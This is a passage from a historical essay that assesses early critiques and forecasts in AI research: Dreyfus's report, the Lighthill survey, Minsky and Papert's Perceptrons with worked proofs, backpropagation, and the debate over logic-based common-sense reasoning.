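Some of Dreyfus's claims were much stronger than others. At one point he wrote that only experiments could show how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics would get, though the slowdown suggested that "the boundary may be near". Later in the report he argued that digital computers are inherently limited because they need information in separate, unambiguous pieces. He gave the example of betting on a horse race, where the result might depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or its jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that worked from a fixed list would sometimes miss the deciding fact.

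He then sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and made a forecast for each, so his report is easier to check against later results than most criticism of AI.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast for digital computers | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Right |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, routine logic | Programmable, with more progress to come | Right |
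| Complex formal | Chess, go, harder mathematical proofs | Programmable only to a small extent | Wrong: computers beat the best players and prove open conjectures |
| Non-formal | Translation of natural language, riddles, recognition of distorted patterns | Out of reach without a new kind of machine | Wrong: neural networks on digital computers do all of these |

### Chess and Mac Hack

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." Two years later the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) recalls that a computing newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as its only comment, though Papert quotes it without the word "still". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs,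 not making a prediction.

Dreyfus was right about that sentence, but he had also written that significant progress in chess would have to wait for a different kind of computer. Mac Hack, which ran on an ordinary digital computer, already played respectable tournament chess. Deep Blue later beat the world champion mostly by what Dreyfus called "counting out", or searching through possible moves. So his forecast was wrong even if it applied only to the methods of the 1960s. He was probably right that strong players zero in on promising moves, but wrong to conclude that a machine would have to do the same.

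Dreyfus's views held up better in Go than in chess. Go has far more legal moves, and programs that relied on search alone never reached the level of the best human players. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network to pick out promising moves and a search to check them. This is close to how Dreyfus described human players, although AlphaGo ran on digital computers.

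Dreyfus also gave a faulty explanation of why programs had done better at checkers than at chess. He wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves at about seven in checkers and thirty in chess. Seven choices at each of twenty moves give $7^{20}$, or about $8 \times 10^{16}$, sequences, and a computer that examined a million of them a second would need about 2,500 years. If Dreyfus meant only that a program can occasionally follow a forced sequence that far, the same is true of chess.

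### Papert's reply

Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly responded to the report and often misrepresented it when they did. Brey describes Newell and Simon as vigorous critics of it. Papert wrote a long, scornful reply, part of which defended Simon. Dreyfus had accused Simon of making the chess prediction look almost fulfilled in a 1962 article. Papert showed that the article was about rules that people could follow by hand to find winning combinations, and that Simon had made its limits plain. Four months later, Simon's group called the existing chess programs "mediocre" in print. Papert's argument was clearly the stronger one, but it doesn't make Simon's ten-year forecast any more accurate.

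He also dealt well with the supposed limits of digital computers. No human bettor considers an infinite number of facts either, and people lose money on horses all the time. Dreyfus had argued that a computer would go round in a circle with language, because the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on each word. Papert answered with two equations:

$$x + y = 101, \qquad x - y = 99$$

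Each unknown depends on the other, yet anyone can work out that $x$ is 100 and $y$ is 1, so mutual dependence is no obstacle in principle. But in practice someone has to write the equations, and nobody could write them for the box in the pen. Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious problem for programs that dealt with speech or text, and remarked that "everyone knows this without Dreyfus".

Papert disputed Dreyfus's claim that the field had stagnated. He complained that Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from an anthology of early papers and ignored newer programs that solved algebra word problems and geometric analogies, or divided a drawing of blocks into separate objects. He also complained that Dreyfus had judged all digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

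The point about capacity has aged very well, since today's AI depends on enormous amounts of computing, but the newer programs have not. A history that Muehlhauser quotes concludes that the techniques of the period were of little use beyond "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas". Papert also described two kinds of extremist, those like Dreyfus and the romantics who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were randomly connected or organised themselves. Modern neural networks start with random weights and adjust them in training, which is closer to what the romantics imagined than to anything Papert was defending. Papert refuted the claim that digital computers must fail, but he gave little reason to think that the programs of his day would succeed.

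### Neural networks and Muehlhauser's verdict

Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s AI were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He doesn't argue this in detail, but he thinks Dreyfus used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. If so, neural networks support Dreyfus's criticisms, because they recognise faces and translate languages without anyone having written the rules.

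This reading is hard to reconcile with the text. Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer lacks ambiguity tolerance "by definition" and that the long-term answer was "non-digital automata". He allowed that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations of its physics and chemistry, but dismissed this as impractical because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. That left hand-written programs. Neural networks are neither hand-written programs nor simulations of the brain's physics and chemistry.

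Dreyfus came close to seeing that learning was the alternative. He agreed with Bar-Hillel that a machine would have to learn about the world before it could translate well. But he thought that learning a language already required the special human abilities, so learning could not be a way around the problem. This was probably his most important mistake. Two researchers he quoted, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, had better diagnosed the problem with pattern recognition. They wrote that no program could yet find for itself the features that distinguish patterns, and that AI would remain artificial until one could. Dreyfus thought even this might be too optimistic. Modern networks do learn their own features, which is a large part of why they work.

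In a 1988 essay, *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart welcomed neural networks as a sign that a system could behave intelligently without a theory of its world. They doubted, however, that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs, emotions and a human-like body. Language models have none of these and can still tell which kind of pen is meant in "the box was in the pen". The models may well have picked up a human sense of what matters from text written by people who do have bodies and needs, as a defender of Dreyfus might argue, but that doesn't make a forecast about what digital machines would be able to do any more accurate.

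Muehlhauser's verdict is therefore about right for language and vision, where hand-written rules failed largely for the reason Dreyfus gave, but it doesn't hold for chess.

### Lighthill's three categories

By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh wanted an American computer. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey, along with comments by four other scientists, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

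Lighthill sorted the research by its purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people in particular jobs, such as reading handwriting, translating documents or guiding missiles. Category C used computers to model the central nervous system. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to bridge the two and consisted of devices that imitated human abilities without doing anything useful.

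Lighthill thought that A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, and that speech recognition and translation had been very disappointing. He found B more disappointing still and questioned the case for funding it. Without B, automation belonged with engineering and brain modelling with biology, and there was no single field of AI left to fund. This implied that A and C would do best as parts of those older subjects and that B had little future. He also rightly questioned predictions that robots would surpass people by 2000.

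### The explosion in numbers

Another of Lighthill's criticisms, which Meyer (2018), in *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence*, treats as decisive, was that programs based on mathematical logic run into the combinatorial explosion. Suppose that a program is looking for a proof of twenty steps and has ten possible moves at each step. If it tries a million sequences a second, trying them all takes

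$$\frac{10^{20}}{10^{6}} = 10^{14}\ \text{seconds} \approx 3\ \text{million years}$$

Now suppose its programmers give it more facts about the world, so that it has twenty possible moves at each step. The search then takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as long, so the extra knowledge has made the program worse.

A good rule of thumb that cuts the ten moves at each step to two leaves only about a million sequences, which the program can search in about a second. But the rule must not discard the right move. If it keeps the right move 90% of the time, the chance that the proof survives all twenty steps is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

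In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were meant to reduce it. Lighthill was disappointed that people had to put detailed knowledge of each subject into a program before it worked. McCarthy answered that representing such knowledge was one of the central problems of AI, and that most researchers expected to make progress on it before machines could acquire much knowledge for themselves. The order turned out to be the reverse, because neural networks develop their own representations as they learn.

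Meyer, who defends Lighthill, thought as late as 2018 that the combinatorial explosion would allow more and more of the best chess players to beat computers again, but this has not happened.

### McCarthy's review and the money

McCarthy objected mainly that the three categories left out AI's own subject, how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is an animal, a person or a machine. The general-purpose models of 2026 support him to some extent, because nobody built them for a single job or to study the brain, yet they do many of the jobs in category A, including translation and reading handwriting. But they derive little from the robots that Lighthill was criticising.

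McCarthy did no better than the critics on chess. Lighthill had complained that programs played only at the level of an experienced amateur, and McCarthy said he stood to lose £250 if they had not improved by 1978. He lost the bet when David Levy, a Scottish chess master, beat the leading program that year. Like Dreyfus, McCarthy expected master-level chess to take more than better searching. He thought programs would need to recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas".

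McCarthy also admitted that AI had faults. Too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked. Others invented a general scheme for intelligence, believed that any problem would fit it, and published predictions of when computers would achieve particular things. He wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

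In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London, where Lighthill argued against McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. By then his survey had already done considerable damage. An overview in the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the research council that lasted almost a decade. Large-scale support returned only after a 1982 review meeting, through the government's Alvey programme. According to one textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used the survey to end support for AI at all but two universities.

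Lighthill had less influence outside Britain. The US government had already cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and its military research agency cut AI spending around 1973, when Congress wanted defence money to go to research with a clear military purpose. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson counts the years from 1975 to 1985 as a boom, because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. In Britain, the research council acted on Lighthill's pessimism, so the lean decade that followed there is poor evidence that he was right.

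## Perceptrons: a mathematical proof read as a forecast

In 1968 Papert criticised the romantics who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected machines. The best-known machine of that kind was the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed in the late 1950s at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines could and could not do. Its main theorems were correct, but many AI researchers took them to mean that neural networks in general had no future, which nobody had proved.

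### Rosenblatt's machine and its learning rule

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, describes the Mark I perceptron in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). The machine filled a room. Its "retina" was a grid of 400 light sensors. Fixed wires, mostly connected at random, ran from the sensors to 512 association units, each of which could receive signals from up to 40 sensors. Adjustable connections ran from the association units to eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. The weight of each adjustable connection was an electrical resistance that a small motor could raise or lower.

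A response unit fires, or gives the output 1, if the weighted sum of its incoming signals reaches a threshold $\theta$:

$$w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_nv_n \ge \theta$$

Otherwise its output is 0. To train the machine, someone shows it a picture and compares its output $o$ with the right answer $t$. Each weight then changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - o)\,v_i$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the answer is right, nothing changes. If the unit should have fired and did not, the weights on its active inputs go up and the threshold comes down. If it fired when it should not have, they move the other way.

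Suppose a unit has weights of 0.2 and 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, and it should fire when only its first input is on. The total is 0.2, so the unit does not fire. A correction with a step of 0.1 raises the first weight to 0.3 and lowers the threshold to 0.5. The second weight stays the same because its input was off. The next correction brings both the first weight and the threshold to 0.4, and the unit fires.

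Rosenblatt proved that if suitable weights exist, this procedure always finds them after a finite number of corrections. The proof was remarkable for 1960, but it does not establish whether such weights exist for a given task.

### The claims of 1958

The US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the perceptron project, presented it to the press in Washington in July 1958. The Mark I machine had not been built yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer. The simulation classified squares by whether they were on the left or right of a field, and it was correct in 97 of 100 trials.

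The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to the newspaper, Rosenblatt made narrower predictions. He expected later perceptrons to recognise people and call out their names, and to handle print, handwriting and spoken commands. After one more step, which he called difficult, they would instantly translate speech into another language. Rosenblatt complained in 1962 that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he had also made strong claims himself, writing in 1959 that the perceptron was "capable of having original ideas".

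The demonstration gave very little support to any of this. A simple perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina, so it could tell left from right without recognising that the shapes were all squares. Rosenblatt acknowledged this in his technical papers, where he was much more careful than the newspaper stories suggest. In 1962 he published a list of fifteen open problems, and he was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognising relations such as one object being inside another.

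None of the 1958 predictions had a date. Neural networks now do everything on Rosenblatt's narrower list, though they have many more layers than the machine he demonstrated and are trained differently.

### Exclusive-or

The simplest task for which no suitable weights exist is "exclusive-or", which means "one or the other but not both". A unit with two inputs should fire if exactly one of them is on. Call the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $\theta$. The four possible inputs give four conditions:

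$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{neither input on, so it must not fire:}\quad & 0 < \theta\\
\text{only the first on, so it must fire:}\quad & w_1 \ge \theta\\
\text{only the second on, so it must fire:}\quad & w_2 \ge \theta\\
\text{both on, so it must not fire:}\quad & w_1 + w_2 < \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 \ge 2\theta$. The first condition makes the threshold positive, so $2\theta > \theta$ and therefore $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights and threshold satisfy all four, and no amount of training can find them.

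A drawing shows the same point. The four inputs are the corners of a square. A single unit divides the square with a straight line and fires for the inputs on one side. The two corners where it should fire are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit gets both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only if both are on. The output unit gets both inputs with weights of 1 and the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

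| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Total at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show the limits of a single-layer perceptron in a 1961 review, though popular accounts often present it as the discovery that destroyed the perceptron in 1969. He also pointed out that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but wrote that nobody had a general way to train the layers in between.

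### What the theorems cover

Minsky and Papert's perceptrons had a layer of association units, so they could compute exclusive-or on two points if one association unit received both. In the book, Minsky and Papert studied the harder question of how much of the picture a single association unit has to receive. They called the largest number of points that any one unit receives the "order" of the machine. They thought a perceptron was interesting only if it could combine many small, local pieces of evidence into a judgment about the whole picture, and they wrote that "if we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory".

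The clearest result in *Perceptrons* is that a perceptron can compute parity, whether the number of points that are on is odd or even, only if at least one association unit receives input from every point on the retina. The Mark I would have needed a unit with 400 incoming wires, but its units were limited to 40.

Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, goes through the proof that a perceptron can compute parity only if some unit receives every point of the retina. Suppose the retina has $n$ points and no unit receives more than $k$ of them. Parity depends only on how many points are on, so the weights can be averaged over every rearrangement of the retina without changing any answer. After that, the total reaching the response unit is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the number of points that are on. Each time that number goes up by one, the total has to cross the threshold, which makes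 $n$ crossings as the number goes from 0 to $n$. A polynomial of degree $k$ can cross a fixed level at most $k$ times, so $k$ must be at least $n$.

The second famous result is about connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved that no fixed limit on the number of points each unit receives is enough to determine this for retinas of every size. On a 100 by 100 grid, they wrote, some units would have to receive many hundreds of points each.

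They gave a simpler argument for machines in which each association unit receives only a small circular area. Take a long figure that is in two pieces. A small change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a small change at the right end, but the two changes together leave the figure in two pieces again. No unit receives both ends. If the original total is $S$, the left change adds $a$ and the right change adds $b$, the perceptron has to satisfy

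$$S < \theta,\qquad S + a \ge \theta,\qquad S + b \ge \theta,\qquad S + a + b < \theta$$

The first two conditions mean that $a$ is positive. But then $S + a + b$ is greater than $S + b$, which already reaches the threshold. This is the same contradiction as in the exclusive-or case, on a larger scale.

These results hold for any machine in which one threshold unit adds up the outputs of units that each receive a limited part of the picture. They hold however the weights are set, so neither better training nor faster hardware would help. They do not hold for networks with more layers, which can compute parity by taking the exclusive-or of the first two points, then the exclusive-or of that result and the third point, and so on. No unit in such a network needs more than three incoming connections.

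The book also contains positive results. For example, perceptrons of order 4 can recognise the outline of a complete circle. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, says that more than half of the book is about surprising things perceptrons can do.

H. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, accepted the theorems but questioned their importance. People can't see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and they can't easily tell which of the two spirals on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so a machine that shared these weaknesses was not a failure from his point of view. This is a good reply for parity but less good for connectedness, because people do separate ordinary objects from their backgrounds, and Rosenblatt had listed this task as one of his worst problems.

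### The conjecture about more layers

Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert saw "no reason to suppose" that the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, would carry over to networks with more layers. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem.

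This was a method forecast with no probability or date, and nothing in the preceding chapters proved it. Some evidence supported it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had developed another successful training rule for a single layer, then "tried, and tried, and tried" to train more than one, as Widrow told Olazaran, but failed. A group at the Stanford Research Institute failed too. Rosenblatt had listed training earlier layers as an open problem. But only a few groups had worked on this, for less than ten years and with very limited machines, which is weak evidence for a claim about a whole class of networks.

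On a narrower reading, the sentence means only that the elegant theory of the simple perceptron would not extend to deeper ones. That claim has held up fairly well, but it does not address whether deeper networks would be useful, which was what researchers and funders wanted to know.

### Did the book end the funding?

No reliable figure exists for how far funding fell. Olazaran found it hard to trace even Rosenblatt's money after the Mark I. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that its grants were around $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never got money on that scale, and Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more "well before" the book came out.

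The other two groups had also left the field by then. Widrow's enthusiasm had dropped by about 1965. His group's single-layer training rule was starting to work very well in antennas at that time, and the rule later became standard in modems. At the Stanford Research Institute, the money for neural networks ran out in about 1966. The researchers hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them the programming language LISP, and got ARPA money to build the robot Shakey. Overall growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and agencies began to ask for more practical results.

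So a book published in 1969 cannot have started the decline. Its arguments may have contributed, because Minsky had been making some of them in print since 1961 and in public quarrels with Rosenblatt. Minsky and Papert wanted to affect funding. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" in the work and said they were motivated partly by the waste of money and effort on misleading practical applications.

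The book probably did more to keep people away from neural networks afterwards. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, and few of the other early researchers were in a position to answer the book. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1980s.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, returned to how the proofs acquired this authority. According to the earlier thesis, symbolic AI had won the money, the students and the prestige, so its supporters' interpretation became the official one. Researchers then remembered the theorems as the reason neural networks had lost, although people had known about the main limitations for years and Rosenblatt's side had treated them as a reason to study bigger networks.

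This account is convincing about the conjecture, which came to be treated as settled although it had no proof. Olazaran goes too far, though, in arguing that technical superiority is defined through the controversy and so cannot explain why one side won. The interviews in the thesis suggest otherwise. Widrow said he stopped working on neural networks because he could not train the middle layers, and he would have had that problem regardless of who controlled the grants.

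### Backpropagation

Hidden units are hard to train because nobody knows what their outputs should be. Rosenblatt's rule needs a right answer $t$ for each unit it trains, and the examples give right answers only for the output units. Threshold units add to the difficulty because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output the same, which gives no sign of whether the change was in a useful direction.

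In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article in *Nature* that made the solution widely known. Their method, backpropagation, replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth function $f$, so that every small change in a weight changes the output slightly. Calculus then gives the effect of each weight on the error. If $s$ is the total input to a unit, each output unit gets an error signal

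$$\delta_o = (t_o - y_o)\,f'(s_o)$$

where $y_o$ is its actual output. Each hidden unit gets a share of the error signals of the units it feeds, in proportion to the weights that connect them:

$$\delta_h = f'(s_h)\sum_o w_{oh}\,\delta_o$$

Every weight then changes by $\eta\,\delta\,v$, where $v$ is the signal arriving on that connection. This is very close to Rosenblatt's rule, with $\delta$ in place of $t - o$. In a network with more layers, the calculation continues backwards layer by layer.

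Backpropagation did not come with the powerful convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had mentioned, and it can settle on weights that still give wrong answers. It nevertheless worked well enough to be useful. Communications of the ACM describes how Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, a technology that went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. The conjecture that more layers would be sterile was therefore wrong if read as a claim about practical results.

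### The reply of 1988

Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue. Liu explains that they thought people had missed the book's point and that history was repeating itself. In an essay the same year, Papert retold the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White, but he denied that this had been their purpose. He wrote that he and Minsky had asked what neural networks were good for, and that researchers who wanted a single mechanism for all intelligence had read the answers as a verdict on neural networks as a whole. His account is fair to the theorems, but it omits the book's intuitive judgment that extending perceptrons to multiple layers would be sterile.

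Papert was not impressed by the new networks, one of which had learned exclusive-or only after 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle. Learning to recognize each of the two correct cases separately would have been much easier than learning both in one network, and Papert thought that the added difficulty could become enormous in larger tasks. He supported this with a theorem. If a retina is divided into areas A, B and C, a perceptron whose association units each receive a single point can tell whether A has more points on than C, and another can tell whether B has more than C. But for a perceptron to tell whether both are true, the number of points that a unit may receive has to grow without limit as the retina gets larger.

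Papert argued that anyone who proposed a new type of network should have to show that it did not have the same problem. He and Minsky suggested that the new theories might be "built on quicksand", because all the successes were on toy problems and nobody had shown that they would hold up at a realistic size. It was reasonable to ask for such evidence in 1988. But Papert went further and wrote that networks "scale very badly". He was again basing a claim about multilayer networks on theorems about simpler ones, and the success of networks with billions of weights has since shown that the claim was wrong.

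An impossibility theorem applies only to the class of machines it describes, and in both 1969 and 1988 the machines that mattered for the forecast were outside that class. Readers can easily miss this because the mathematics is correct and most of them don't check the definitions. Block, on the other side, reasoned in much the same way. He found Rosenblatt's convergence theorem encouraging because it showed that the simplest networks could learn, which suggested to him that more complicated ones might do something interesting. He turned out to be right, but that didn't follow from the theorem either. Only experiments with multilayer networks could have shown who was right, and by the time *Perceptrons* appeared, most of the people trying them had moved on to other work.

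## Whether machine intelligence needs a formal mathematical theory

In 1988 Papert wanted anyone who proposed a new kind of neural network to show first that it would still work at a realistic size. Others have gone further and held that machine intelligence needs a formal mathematical theory. This can mean that the machine itself must reason in formal logic, drawing each conclusion from stated facts by fixed rules. It can also mean that the machine's builders need a mathematical theory of intelligence from which they can derive a design. In its weakest form, the claim is that the builders need some mathematics, such as the calculus behind backpropagation. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

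### Shannon's three routes

Claude Shannon compared the available methods in a 1963 article, which Muehlhauser quotes at length. In the logical approach, a programmer looks for a decision procedure, a method guaranteed to solve every problem in a given class. Shannon's example was Hao Wang's program for proving theorems in symbolic logic. He pointed out that some problems have no suitable procedure, and that writing one requires a deep and detailed understanding of the problem.

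Shannon expected the most over the next ten or twenty years from the heuristic approach, which relies on rules of thumb. He thought the neurological approach, which imitates networks of nerve cells, had a long-range future, but he expected nothing spectacular from it in that period unless neurophysiology made a real breakthrough. The largest simulated networks had a few thousand cells, while he put the number in the brain at ten billion (the modern estimate is 86 billion). He wrote that even with ten billion components, nobody would know how to connect them.

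Shannon was right about the next twenty years, since backpropagation became widely known only in 1986. He was also right that neural networks had a future after that, but the breakthrough did not come from neurophysiology. Engineers still can't say how ten billion components should be connected to produce intelligence. They don't need to, because they fix a general layout and let training set the strength of each connection.

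### McCarthy's case for logic

John McCarthy wanted to use logic for much more than proving theorems. At a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, he described a program he hoped to write, called the advice taker. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist worked on problems in logic, but its rules of thumb were part of its code. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed writing everyday facts and the rules of thumb for using them as sentences in a formal language. People could then improve the program by telling it things, without knowing much about how it worked. He thought a program could not learn something unless it was capable of being told it.

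His example was a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program starts with sentences such as

$$\text{at}(\text{I}, \text{desk}), \qquad \text{at}(\text{desk}, \text{home}), \qquad \text{at}(\text{car}, \text{home})$$

Other sentences state that the home and the airport are in the same county, that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and that anything at a place is also at any place that contains it. From these and a few general rules about actions and goals, the program deduces that the man should walk to his car.

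General rules save a lot of writing. Listing every pair of places in the county that one can drive between would take $n(n-1)/2$ sentences for $n$ places, or 499,500 for a thousand places. McCarthy said that starting the machine with such a list would be cheating, because people clearly don't carry one in their heads.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said that McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the few that mattered, and why it should conclude that the man ought to walk to his car when a taxi might be cheaper or he might prefer to cancel the flight. McCarthy's example also left out time. Bar-Hillel said that McCarthy would have to make the argument many orders of magnitude more complicated for it to be sound.

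McCarthy replied that he had never meant the example as a practical plan. He thought the example already raised the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. This method forecast did badly. Almost thirty years later, in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he described the advice taker as "still far from being immediately realizable". Most working programs used logic more narrowly, with facts that held only in the program's own small domain and that other programs usually couldn't use.

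McCarthy still had good reasons for wanting logic. In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (1990), he pointed out that the supplier of a fact doesn't have to know who will use it or for what. He compared the usual method, changing a program's code or data directly, to "education by brain surgery". He also argued that science depends on common sense. The formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ gives the distance a body falls in a given time, but a robot can't work out from the formula alone which object is the body or whether the formula applies.

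The difficulty becomes clear with a fact as simple as "birds fly". The obvious way to write it in logic is

$$\forall x\,(\text{bird}(x) \rightarrow \text{flies}(x))$$

which means that anything that is a bird flies. If someone adds that penguins are birds and do not fly, a single penguin is enough to make the facts contradict one another, and in ordinary logic anything at all follows from a contradiction. The programmer could list the exceptions in advance, but nobody would think to list a bird whose feet are set in concrete.

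Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one. People don't reason like that. If a customer orders a bird cage, McCarthy observed, the builder assumes that it should have a top, and drops the assumption on hearing that the bird is a penguin. From the late 1970s, McCarthy and others developed "nonmonotonic" logics to allow for this. In a simplified form of his version, the rule becomes

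$$\forall x\,(\text{bird}(x) \wedge \neg\text{abnormal}(x) \rightarrow \text{flies}(x))$$

so a bird flies unless it is abnormal. The program then assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. A bird it knows nothing else about flies. A bird whose feet are in concrete does not, provided the program can work out that concrete prevents flight.

The new logics raised new problems, including the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1986. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. The program is given the rules that things normally stay as they are, that a loaded gun kills, and that shooting empties it. People conclude that Fred dies, but the rules also allow an outcome in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Each outcome contains one exception to the rule that things stay as they are, so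 counting exceptions can't separate them. Vladimir Lifschitz soon found axioms that gave the right answer, though McCarthy expected that they would need further changes. The field still needed new mathematics to conclude that a shot man dies, so it was a long way from a program that could plan a trip to the airport.

### Neats and scruffies

By 1981 the two sides of this disagreement had names, "neats" and "scruffies". The psychologist Robert Abelson wrote that neats want things to be orderly and predictable, while scruffies take life as it comes. He credited the distinction to a colleague, evidently Roger Schank of Yale University, according to the newsgroup discussion *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996). In it, the philosopher Aaron Sloman recalled that researchers at Stanford, McCarthy's university, had favoured logic and general methods in the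 1970s, while those at MIT thought a program needed a lot of specialised knowledge for each subject.

Schank and Abelson stored knowledge of familiar situations in "scripts", outlines of what usually happens in them. Suppose a story says that John went to a restaurant, ordered lobster, paid and left. A program with a restaurant script can fill in that he ate the lobster without having to prove it from axioms about food and money.

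Minsky had made a similar proposal in 1974, in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*. His "frames" were stereotyped descriptions with default details that the program kept until something contradicted them. In an appendix, Minsky attacked the use of logic for common sense and predicted, "I think such attempts will continue to fail." One reason he gave was that a program with a rule against crossing the road when a car is coming can't be required to prove that no car is coming, because usually no such proof exists. Another was that adding axioms about relevance doesn't stop a logical system from drawing useless conclusions, since it will still draw all of them, along with new ones about their irrelevance.

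Minsky also used the example of nearness. It seems reasonable that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C, but a system that applies this rule without limit will conclude that everything is near everything else. People know when to stop applying the rule. Minsky wanted a program to store that knowledge too, and he thought logic made this hard by keeping facts entirely separate from the rules of inference. Bar-Hillel had raised the same problem with nearness in 1958, because he took McCarthy's "at" to mean "near".

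Minsky's forecast about logic was correct. No system built on logical deduction ever acquired the everyday knowledge of a child. But frames and scripts didn't succeed outside narrow subjects either, because people still had to write them all by hand.

The most damaging criticism came from McDermott, who had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic but gave up on the logicist project in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He argued that little everyday reasoning is deduction, so there was not much point in writing down in logic what people know before deciding how a program would use it. McCarthy replied in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), written before the article appeared in print. He accepted that it takes more than deduction to work out how a soda cup came to be empty, but he thought deduction was an essential part of it. He called logic "the only game in town" and said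 that anyone who wanted to beat the logicists would need a much better method that was not "just logic in disguise". He bet that people who devised a new formalism for common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

The bet is hard to settle because nobody ever devised the new formalism. Language models learned common sense from ordinary text, and their designers did not build in the kind of logic McCarthy had in mind. Something like logical rules may have formed in their weights during training. But the models are much better at common sense than any logical system was, so McCarthy's opponents did eventually meet his challenge.

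Jon Doyle, who had developed nonmonotonic logic with McDermott, took a position between the two. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), he agreed that most reasoning is not deduction. Most of what follows logically from a set of beliefs is useless, and which conclusions are worth drawing depends on what someone wants. Of two people with the same beliefs, one could therefore behave intelligently and the other stupidly. But Doyle thought that designers should describe formally what a program was to believe, prefer and do before they wrote it, even if the program itself did not reason in logic.

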